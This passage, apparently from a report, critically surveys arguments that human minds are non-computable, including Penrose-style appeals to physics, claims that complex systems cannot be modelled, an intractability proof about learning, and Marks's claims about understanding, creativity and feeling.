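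Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, criticised such proposals in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) and a 2006 follow-up paper. He objected that Siegelmann's networks produce non-computable outputs only because someone has put non-computable numbers into them. A Turing machine with the same digits written on its tape could give the same answers.

If the strengths of connections in the brain are real numbers, they are probably non-computable without anyone having to put the numbers in, because almost all real numbers are non-computable. But they could help solve the halting problem only if their digits encoded the right answers, and there is no reason to expect that. An arbitrary non-computable number is no more useful than an endless series of coin tosses.

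Noise also undermines these networks, because they use more digits of their weights the longer they run, and even small random disturbances make all but the first few digits useless. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that under realistic kinds of noise, such networks can recognise no more patterns than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Signals in the brain are noisy too, so it cannot use infinitely many digits of its connection strengths even if they exist.

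### Undecidability and simulating the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a much larger claim. They say that the universe as a whole cannot be a computer simulation, because no algorithm could reproduce all of it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A computational theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.
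2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the language of this system have no proof in it. These include physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes.
3. A complete theory therefore needs something non-algorithmic. Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate", which certifies truths that no program can list, and they hold that it exists in nature.
4. A simulation only follows an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out.

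Faizal, Krauss and colleagues cite Lucas and Penrose as having shown that people can understand truths beyond formal proof, and they suggest that objective reduction is one way the truth predicate acts on the world. Their companion paper seems to have become more cautious. They originally cited it as *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete*, but it is now titled *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025).

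In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) objects that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about where they lead. His example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Any laptop can run the game, but because its patterns can imitate any Turing machine, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* made the same objection in November 2025.

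This objection defeats the argument as it stands, and the physical examples that Faizal and colleagues give do not answer it. For instance, no algorithm can determine for every material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one. But that result concerns what happens as a piece of the material grows without limit. A program can still calculate the energy levels of any finite piece, which is all a simulation of that piece would need.

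The paper also misstates a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues say instead that a formal system can neither prove nor refute any sufficiently complex statement. But if *n* is a very long number with no pattern in its digits, "*n* = *n*" is a highly complex statement with a trivial proof.

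Faizal and colleagues define their truth predicate so that no program can list what it certifies. This is open to the objection Davis made to Siegelmann's networks, because they build non-computability into the definition and then find that a computer cannot reproduce it.

Redden overstates his case when he says that the Church–Turing thesis prevents anyone from building a hypercomputer, since that thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules. But he is right that a better argument would have to identify a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to a non-computable problem. Penrose's version of collapse would be such a process if his conjecture were true, but Faizal and colleagues offer no new evidence that it is.

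## Whether living minds are too complex to be computed

Some opponents of AI argue, without relying on Gödel's theorem or new physics, that a living brain is so intricate, and so bound up with its body and surroundings, that no program could do what it does. This can mean that no algorithm would produce human behaviour, or that such an algorithm may exist but nobody could find it or no computer could run it in a reasonable time. Either would limit what engineers could build, but only the first would make minds non-computable.

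### Impossible or merely difficult

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. They first ask what each objection is about: the outputs a system gives for its inputs, the algorithm that produces them, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. Then they grade its force:

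- Degree 1: consciousness depends on something other than computation, or on more than computation, but a digital system might still have it.
- Degree 2: a digital system could perhaps be conscious, but there are serious practical obstacles.
- Degree 3: no digital system could be conscious.

Six of the fourteen bear on this report's question:

| Objection | What it is about | Degree |
|---|---|---|
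| Minds know truths that no formal system can prove (Lucas and Penrose) | Outputs | 3 |
| Consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment | Outputs | 3 |
| Consciousness is computable but would take far too long to compute | Outputs | 2 |
| Consciousness needs continuous, analog processing | Algorithm | 3 |
| Brains are far more complex than AI models at every scale | Physical material | 2 |
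| Consciousness arises only in living, self-maintaining things | Physical material | 1 |

The classification is about consciousness, but the objections about outputs also concern capability. A degree 3 objection about outputs implies that conscious beings can solve some problem that digital computers cannot. An objection about physical material need not imply this.

Several of these objections can come from a single school of thought. Enactivists, who explain the mind through a living body's interactions with its environment, might mean that those interactions are non-computable, that they are analog, or that only living things can have them. Campero and colleagues also cite the same book, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for both the claim that consciousness is strictly non-computable and the claim that it is merely intractable.

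### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible "for mathematical reasons". By AGI they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the world about as well as they do. The argument runs as follows:

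1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour accurately enough for the purpose.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

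They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple machines, whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics and logic. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time.
- It has many kinds of parts, which interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act in it at once.
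- Averages over its possible states do not predict its course (it is "non-ergodic").
- An outside source of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing.
- It is chaotic.

Weather has most of these features, and Landgrebe and Smith think that brains and languages have all of them.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in their second edition. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the first edition, and the main changes include applying the argument to large language models. Landgrebe and Smith also discuss practical know-how, which they say AI researchers ignore, and add a chapter on the limits of physics. None of these changes proves that some human ability is non-computable.

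### Whether better mathematics is impossible

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, distinguishes two claims in the statement that complex systems "cannot" be modelled. What he calls the Epistemic Cannot is the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling such systems, while the Logical Cannot is the claim that no such method can exist.

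Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot and compare it to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith instead explain why each existing method fails, often with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model", and this supports only the Epistemic Cannot.

They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be developed. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that developing it would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus. That comparison suggests the problem is extremely hard but not impossible in principle, whereas no revolution could produce a program that solves the halting problem. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer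 ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also points out that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on calls such systems "algorithmic". They answer that the textbook means rules at work in nature, which people cannot discover and write down. This answer weakens their case, because if a brain follows rules that an algorithm could carry out, its behaviour is computable whether or not anyone discovers the rules.

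The book does contain one short argument that would apply to future methods as well as present ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer is a logic system, so anything that runs on it is a process in a logic system, and that it can therefore adequately model only other logic systems. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A program can represent a storm, for example, without having the storm's physical properties.

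Landgrebe and Smith also say that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to mean that a complete model would need impossibly long computations, but growing errors and long computations are different problems. If an error doubles at every step, forecasting one step further takes only one more binary digit of accuracy in the starting state. A computer can easily carry the extra digits, but nobody can measure the starting state of a real brain or storm that precisely.

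### Predicting a storm and simulating one

An approximation can show how a system typically behaves even when it can't predict the system's exact course. The rule described earlier, which repeatedly replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), is an example. If one series starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000000001, the second soon becomes useless for predicting the first. But over many thousands of steps, both should spend about a third of their time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4.

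Similarly, a weather simulation that starts with slightly wrong temperatures cannot predict whether it will rain on your street at three o'clock a month from now. It can still produce realistic weather for that month, with the right kinds of fronts and storms. A simulated hurricane can form over warm water and weaken over land even if no real hurricane follows the same path.

Simon uses hurricanes to show that the word "emulate" is ambiguous. It can mean predicting where and when a particular hurricane will make landfall, or simulating a new hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Chaos makes the first impossible beyond a short period, but not the second. A machine with human-level intelligence would only have to emulate minds in the second sense, by making sensible choices rather than the same choices as a particular person.

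Exact prediction matters more to someone who wants a computer to continue their own life after death, but even they may not need it. If a few of their neurons had fired differently this morning, they might have made different decisions all day without being any less intelligent, and most people would say they were still the same person.

Landgrebe and Smith would object that my example with numbers is too easy, because the proportions never change, whereas a brain is non-ergodic and keeps acquiring new habits and ideas. But a simulation can calculate each state from the one before, without relying on averages, so the simulated brain's habits can change too. Simon adds that programs can have several of the seven features themselves. For example, a neural network's parameters change as it trains, and its training can be chaotic or nearly so.

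They also object that a program whose outputs resemble those of a complex system is still not a complex system. That is true, but it matters only if intelligence requires a complex system. They doubt that a machine could look after small children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty remark. These are good tests, but they measure capability, so a machine could pass them by any method.

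In an earlier paper, Landgrebe and Smith based their argument on the environment instead of the brain. They argued that people cope with complex systems such as weather, markets and other people. A computer could cope only by modelling these systems adequately, which they said it cannot do, so people must be doing something other than computing. Simon answers that people do not cope as well as this suggests. They cannot predict next month's weather, so they pack both sunscreen and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. People do not have the control over events that an adequate model would provide. They cope only in the sense of muddling through with rules of thumb, which a computer can use too.

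Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be reliable in a way that only mathematical proof can guarantee, but Rapaport notes that human drivers offer no such guarantee. He suggests asking whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also thinks imperfect models may be necessary for intelligence, because a mind that tried to represent every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act.

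Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded a perfect model. They say that nobody can model even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness, because nobody understands how the parrot solves a problem it has never met. This is a better argument than the one Rapaport attributes to them, and the comparison with weather does not answer it, because neuroscientists have no equations for thought as good as those meteorologists have for moving air. But the argument rests on ignorance about how brains work, so it counts against AI only if engineers need that knowledge to build it.

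### Building a machine without a model of the brain

The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that engineers must emulate the brain. Engineers do not build learning systems this way. To make a language model, they choose a general type of neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect a very large amount of text. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with what follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can write fluently. Engineers do all this without writing down equations for a brain, and nobody fully understands the resulting network.

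Such a network is still a mathematical model, but it models text that people have produced, not the blood vessels and ion channels that helped produce it. Rapaport draws a general distinction between simulating a system, which means giving the same outputs by any method, and emulating it, which means also going through the same internal steps. He thinks simulation is enough for most AI researchers.

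The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that emulating a brain is a different project from building a machine with human abilities. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the worm's neurons, of which there are only 302. Yet *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review on Astral Codex Ten, notes that nobody could model its behaviour. This is good evidence that emulating a human brain will be very hard. But by 2023 engineers had already built programs that could hold a conversation, so machines can acquire some human abilities long before anyone can emulate a worm.

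Landgrebe and Smith have an objection specific to learning systems. A network learns from samples, and they believe no collection of samples could be adequate for human conversation. After a few exchanges, a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy. People also keep saying new things, so the patterns in the data change.

The number of possible conversations is not an obstacle, because a network does not have to see each one in training, just as a child does not have to hear every sentence before saying a new one. Changing patterns are a more serious problem, since a network trained on old data can fail in new conditions. Testing can show how often this happens. In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately to any given conversation. Within a year,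 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he agreed with them that it did not understand what it was saying.

### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published an argument that does include a proof. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, is about whether anyone could produce a human-like system by machine learning, even with perfect data. They define the task roughly as follows:

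- There is a set of possible situations, and in each of them some behaviours count as human-like.
- The learner can draw examples of situations and human behaviour from a probability distribution D, which determines how often each example turns up.
- The learner must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds to situations drawn from D in a human-like way noticeably more often than guessing would.

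According to the theorem, no learning method can do this reliably in polynomial time if a widely believed conjecture about computational difficulty is true. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ instead, a problem of size 60 takes about 10¹⁸ steps.

To prove the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learner could also tell two kinds of data set apart. In the first kind, some short program fits the data perfectly, while in the second, no short program does noticeably better than guessing. A fast learner would succeed on the first kind and fail on the second. Complexity theorists have shown that telling the two apart is intractable if the conjecture is true, so in that case no fast learner can exist.

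The theorem does not show that human behaviour is non-computable. With unlimited time, a learner could try every program up to the length limit and keep the one that fits the examples best. In Campero and colleagues' terms, the argument is a degree 2 objection about outputs, although the difficulty is in finding the program rather than running it.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about D. The proof shows that no fast method works for every distribution the definition allows. Concluding that human behaviour is intractable to learn also requires assuming that its distribution is among the hard ones, or at least has no structure that makes it easier to learn.

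Secret codes illustrate the difference between learning every possible distribution and learning human behaviour. Suppose each example pairs a message in a good secret code with the original. A short program containing the key would decode every message, but no one knows a fast way to find that program from the examples. A learner that must handle every possible distribution has to handle this one too. But people do not design their behaviour to hide the rules behind it, and they often try to make those rules clear because they want others to understand them.

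Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the real distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. A system whose biases suit human data may learn quickly from it even though it would fail on codes. Evolution presumably gave children such biases, since they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples.

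The theorem also sets a low standard for success, which makes it stronger as mathematics but harder to reconcile with experience. A language model's replies suit the conversation far more often than random strings of words would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that conversation is only part of human behaviour, and that a theorem about how difficulty grows with problem size does not rule out success on problems of limited size. Both points are fair, but engineers only ever face problems of limited size, so they cannot use the theorem to determine which human abilities are out of reach.

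### Uses that nobody can list in advance

The biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, with the computer scientist Andrea Roli, argue that the trouble starts before any learning or calculation does. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for something that an object or situation allows an organism to do. Their argument is roughly this:

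1. An organism has goals of its own, because it has to keep itself alive.
2. In pursuing these goals, it finds new affordances in the things around it.
3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance, or deduce the new uses from the old ones.
4. An algorithm can only work within a set of possibilities that someone has defined for it.
5. Therefore no algorithm can do what organisms do, and AGI is out of reach for algorithms.

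A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, stir the paint or wedge a door. Tied to a pole, it can spear a fish. Knowing that it opens tins does not help you deduce that it can spear fish, and the list of uses has no obvious end. Kauffman also tells of engineers who were trying to build a tractor, but the engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis they put it on. Eventually they noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

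These examples make it plausible that no one can write out all the uses of a screwdriver. But "cannot be listed in advance" can mean several things, and most of them have nothing to do with non-computability:

- The list never ends. The same is true of the even numbers, which a simple program can print one after another.
- There is no fact about exactly what counts as a use. In that case there is no definite set of uses, and so nothing for a program to compute or fail to compute.
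- The set is definite, but no program could print all its members and nothing else. This would be non-computability in the strict sense, as with the programs that run for ever.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would need to prove the last of these, and also show that people can do what the program cannot. Nobody has ever produced a complete list of the uses of a screwdriver, because people find one use at a time, when they need it.

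A program can do something similar without a list. One that prints every possible string of letters, shortest first, will eventually describe every use that anyone could put into words, along with an enormous amount of nonsense, so the hard part is recognising a good idea. For the tractor, a program could start with the shape, weight and stiffness of every part, and search for any arrangement that holds the wheels in place without breaking. If it tried bolting the axles to the engine block, its calculations would show that this works, even if nobody had told it that an engine block can be a chassis.

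Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can reply that someone had to choose which properties to include. A program given only the block's shape, weight and stiffness will never discover that it rings like a bell when struck. This limits programs that work on a fixed description of the world more than it limits a robot that can strike the block and listen. The robot's sensors restrict what it can discover, but so do a person's senses, and both can use instruments to detect more. Language models do not work from a list of uses either, since they can in principle produce any text up to a certain length.

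Like Penrose's claims about the brain, the argument needs some non-computable physical process in living things. Otherwise a simulated organism could find new uses for things just as a real one does. The screwdriver example gives no evidence of such a process. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), a later paper in the same tradition, argues that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational". Its case depends less on how many uses a thing has than on the claim that organisms, unlike machines, have goals that make some uses matter to them.

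## Understanding, creativity and feeling as non-algorithmic traits

The engineer Robert J. Marks argues more simply that some of the most familiar human traits are non-computable. He set out the case in his 2022 book *Non-Computable You* and has repeated it in many talks. Marks is a professor at Baylor University and directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence at the Discovery Institute, which published the book. In a letter proposing two lectures, Marks (2026) still held that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He says that his arguments echo Penrose's, but they cover much more than mathematics. Marks's *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an extract from the book, gives the core of the argument:

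1. Computers can only follow algorithms.
2. A task that nobody could express as an algorithm is non-computable, so no computer can do it.
3. Some human traits are non-algorithmic, including emotion, sentience, creativity and understanding.
4. Therefore AI will never have these traits.

The first two premises are close to definitions, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third. Marks leads up to it with the halting problem. In a 2019 talk quoted in Mind Matters' *Computer Prof*, an article on his centre's news site, he discussed that problem, then asked whether people do things that nobody can write code for, and said they do. But the halting problem does not support this answer, since no one has shown that people can solve it either.

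Marks also compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians could prove this impossible because they had worked out exactly which lengths the tools can construct. Nobody has defined creativity or understanding precisely enough for a similar proof.

Marks uses the word "algorithm" broadly. His examples include a recipe for German chocolate cake and directions to his house, and he says that chemical reactions follow algorithms too. If so, the brain's chemistry is algorithmic, and it is hard to see where a non-algorithmic trait would come from. Marks can answer that the mind is more than the brain, which is the subject of the other lecture he proposed. But a separate mind could affect what people say only by making some neurons behave differently than they would under chemistry alone, and biologists could look for such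 differences.

### Understanding

Marks uses a law student from the novel *The Paper Chase* to show that knowledge is not intelligence. The student can recite any case after reading it once, but he cannot use what he has memorised, and he flounders in his course. Understanding in this example is an ability, which the student's professor could test by giving him an unfamiliar case. A computer that handled unfamiliar cases well would have the ability the student lacks, and Marks gives no argument that this is impossible.

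Marks uses the word differently when he turns to computers. IBM's Watson program gave many correct answers against two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In Mind Matters' *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook*, Marks says that Watson understood neither the questions nor its answers. He relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment Searle (1980) introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs*.

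Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story does not mention it. Schank's program could answer questions like this too, and some researchers believed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle argued against them as follows:

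1. Imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a locked room with a supply of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell the man which symbols to pass back, and he recognises them only by their shapes.
3. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and those he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's.
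4. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he does not understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

In Marks's version, the room contains filing cabinets full of cards, each with a question and a prepared answer. This makes the room seem less intelligent than Searle's, where the rules can be any program. Searle meant his argument to cover "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena".

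The best-known objection is the systems reply. On this view, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some people say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

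Searle's answer assumes that if the man lacks understanding, so does every process he carries out. But suppose he instead memorised a chess program written as operations on numbers, so that he had no idea it was about chess. He would produce excellent moves, yet honestly say that he could not play. Searle could reply that good chess is only a matter of output and that understanding is something more, which may be true, but memorising the rules does not show it. In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply, since nobody claims that the system gives the man himself any special powers. Searle, in turn, fairly complains that his critics insist that the system understands without giving an argument that it does.

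Whether or not Searle is right, the Chinese room gives no reason to think that understanding is non-computable. Searle assumes that a program can produce all the right answers, and a Turing machine could do anything the man does by following written rules. Searle still assumes the answers are right when his critics imagine a program that simulates every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes, has the man open and close the valves, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand the answers.

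Searle also says that people are machines and that they run "any number of computer programs". He argues that a program has only syntax (rules for arranging symbols) and that no amount of syntax gives the symbols meaning. He thinks that brains produce meaning through their biology. This is close to position B on Penrose's list, which holds that a computer could simulate everything the brain does without having the brain's awareness. If Searle is right, a machine might do all of a lawyer's work without understanding any law, so Marks needs another argument for his claim that AI will never replace lawyers.

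What counts as evidence of understanding therefore depends on which sense of the word people have in mind. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a disagreement about language models and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Some people believe that the models pass and take this as a sign of thinking, some say that they pass but are not intelligent, and some deny that they pass. More conversations could settle whether the models pass, but not whether a model that passes understands anything, because people disagree about whether conversation is good evidence of understanding.

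### Creativity

Marks calls creativity the "most testable" of the non-computable traits. His preferred test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted more than surprise, because programmers can be surprised simply by their own mistakes. A system passes their test if it meets three conditions, which Marks quotes in *Machines with Minds?*:

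- The system produces some output, such as a poem.
- The output is not due to a hardware fluke, and the system can repeat the process that led to it.
- The system's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

Marks says that no AI has passed the test. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought ingenious and unlike anything a human would do. Marks argues that this was not creative, because AlphaGo was playing Go as its programmers had trained it to do. He says it would have passed if it had also beaten all challengers at Parcheesi without being programmed to, or had tried to psychoanalyse Lee.

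His other example comes from his own research for the US Office of Naval Research. He and Ben Thompson used a program to search for rules that would keep a swarm of simulated "dweebs" alive as long as possible while "bullies" hunted them. To their surprise, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles around the room while the others huddled in a corner, and after the bullies killed it, another took its place. Marks says this also fails the test, since he had programmed the computer to look for strategies that would prolong the swarm's life. The program would have passed if the dweebs had begun killing bullies, a strategy that was not available to it.

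Marks quotes the definition from Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci but applies a different test. They ask whether the designers can explain an output, while he asks whether it goes beyond what the designers programmed. The dweebs fail both tests, because Marks can explain what they did. Systems that learn are a harder case. The engineers who build a language model do not write code for sonnets, insults or amateur psychoanalysis, yet the model can produce all three. This resembles the Parcheesi example, so it should count as a pass. Marks could answer that the engineers programmed the model to learn from text and that it is still doing that. But that description would cover anything a learning system did, so no learning system could ever pass.

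The original definition has a similar problem with the word "explain". Engineers can explain how they trained a model and how it calculates each word. If that counts as explaining the output, the model fails the test every time. If they must also explain why a poem compares the moon to a coin, they often cannot, and the model passes. But it would also pass with a terrible poem or a wrong answer to a sum, as long as nobody could explain the result. And if researchers later traced the coin image to its source, the same poem would no longer count as creative. The test therefore depends on what the designers know, not on how original or good the work is.

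Selmer Bringsjord, the philosopher and computer scientist who conceived the test, recognizes part of this problem. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he told Marks that deep learning had made it necessary to update the test. He would now appeal to an ideal observer who knows everything that went into the system. This deals with designers who know too little, but such an observer could calculate every output of any program step by step. If calculating an output counts as explaining it, no program can pass, and neither can a person whose brain is computable. One would therefore have to settle the dispute about mechanism before using the test to show that people are different.

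Bringsjord points out that no neuroscientist can explain how John Updike's brain produced a page of his fiction, but this shows only that present-day neuroscientists are not ideal observers. Vice reports that Bringsjord does not mind if no machine ever passes his test, because he means it to put progress in AI in perspective.

The computer scientist Mark Riedl considered the original test too unclear to apply and proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0. As R&D World describes it, a person asks the machine for a certain kind of work that meets chosen criteria, then judges whether it has produced one. A referee checks that the request is possible. The test measures capability, regardless of how well the designers understand the machine.

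Marks has also argued that once someone reduces a concept to a formula that a computer can use, it is by definition no longer creative. By that definition computers cannot be creative, but the definition does not limit what they can produce. An engineer who needed a better engine would welcome a computer's design whether or not anyone called it creative. Marks adds that programmers cannot write programs more creative than they are themselves. Yet AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, so programs can at least surpass their makers in skill.

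None of these arguments uses "non-computable" in its mathematical sense. A poet's lifetime output is finite, so some program could print it all. Making the claim precise would require defining a function, such as one that classifies every possible poem as creative or not, and proving that no program computes it, but Marks does neither.

### Comparing the ideas of people and machines

Psychologists have a more modest approach. They ask people to rate ideas without trying to define creativity exactly. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, set three problems: how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, how to deal with disruptive staff parties, and how society could save water. Each solution was to be 50 to 100 words long. There were four ways of working:

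- 102 pairs of people discussed the problems in an online chatroom.
- The language model GPT-4 produced a single solution by itself.
- One GPT-4 agent proposed a solution and another criticised it.
- Two GPT-4 agents both criticised and revised the solution.

The pairs of AI agents kept going until one of them rated the solution ten out of ten for creativity, which took about four exchanges on average. Trained judges then rated all 1,212 solutions, and rated the AI pairs' ideas more creative and more novel than the human pairs' on all three problems. GPT-4 by itself also did better than the human pairs on the two workplace problems, but was no more creative on saving water. Usefulness ratings were less consistent, although all the AI solutions to the water problem were rated more useful than the human ones.

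The experiment does not show that GPT-4 was more creative than people in general. Nobody worked alone, and Luan and colleagues note that people often hold back or settle too early on safe ideas when they work together. The human pairs signed up for a 40-minute session at £7, whereas the AI pairs continued until they met a target. Because the solutions were so short, the judges may also have rewarded polished writing. On the other hand, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is well behind current models.

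Another recent study, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), is about ideas that people have and AI systems miss. It uses a task very like the screwdriver example in the previous section. 241 people listed unusual uses for a brick and a knife, giving 3,425 uses in 481 lists. The researchers matched each list with one of the same length from GPT-5-mini. They also collected ten uses for a brick from each of 66 language models.

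Comparing whole collections of answers makes sense because a model could write one excellent list and then give nearly the same list to everyone who asked, which ratings of single ideas would not reveal. But even if today's models do overlook some uses that people think of, that does not show that no program could find them.

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments comparing the creativity of people and language models. People did better in some and the models did better in others. The paper suggests that the results differ because the procedures and the people varied and the models kept improving. So it is unclear which is more creative, and the answer probably depends on the task.

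Even so, the results count against one version of Marks's claim. GPT-4 is an algorithm, so if creativity means having ideas that trained judges find creative, an algorithm can have some of it. Marks could say that the judges mistook an imitation for real creativity. But if no one could tell the two apart by rating the results, creativity is not as testable as he said.

### Feeling

Marks's simplest example of a non-algorithmic trait is the taste of a lemon. When you bite into one, you taste its sourness, and no description could give that experience to a man born without taste or smell. Marks infers that nobody could write software that has the experience. He says the same about the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia.

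The example shows that hearing an experience described is different from having it, but not that no algorithm could produce the experience. Marks's own cake recipe illustrates this, since following the recipe produces a cake even though hearing it does not. Marks would need to show that a machine carrying out the right procedure would still feel nothing.

He could reply that a cake also takes flour and eggs, and a computer has only symbols to work with. This is a better argument, but it is about what a computer is made of, not what it can compute. Searle compares the mind to photosynthesis. A program could calculate each step by which a leaf makes sugar without producing any sugar, and photosynthesis would still be computable. If experience depends on living tissue in a similar way, a computer could simulate a person perfectly and feel nothing, even if everything in the person's brain were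 computable.

Computability is a property of functions, and the taste of a lemon is not a function, so the taste is neither computable nor non-computable. When a person tastes a lemon and winces, the wince is an output, and an engineer could build a robot with an acid sensor that winces too. The engineer could also make the robot describe the taste and choose limes over lemons. We can ask whether some program would give all the responses that a person gives. But two people could agree on the complete list of inputs and outputs and still disagree about whether the robot tasted anything. The experience is not on that list, so it cannot be an output that a Turing machine fails to compute.

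Marks makes a similar distinction himself in *The Software of the Gaps*, where he says that machines may mimic love but will never feel it. He says he could easily write a program that prints "I love you!" and draws a smiley face. This is a good reason not to infer feelings from a machine's statements alone, but it does not show that much more complicated programs feel nothing. Marks also accuses people who expect conscious software of filling gaps in their knowledge with future code, as others fill them with God. He is right that complexity alone is no reason to expect consciousness, but the fact that we don't know how a program could be conscious does not prove that it couldn't be.

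Marks's simulated dweebs appeared to shake with fear as they huddled in the corner, but he explains that they were only adjusting their positions to stay as far as possible from the nearest bully. Once we know this, we no longer have a reason to think they were afraid. Searle likewise says that we would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like a person, but would stop if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Yet human fear has a mechanism too, and scientists who traced every nerve impulse that made a patient tremble would not conclude that the patient felt nothing.

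Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce feelings, and other people have brains like ours, so we infer that they have feelings too. This inference is much weaker for a computer. What a language model says about its feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to write from people describing theirs. Better evidence would require a well-supported theory of which processes produce experience, and a search for those processes inside the machine. Proving that some human behaviour was non-computable would not help determine whether a computer has feelings, because a device that solved the halting problem might feel nothing, and an animal might suffer even if a program could predict everything it did.

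### Hard to define and impossible to compute

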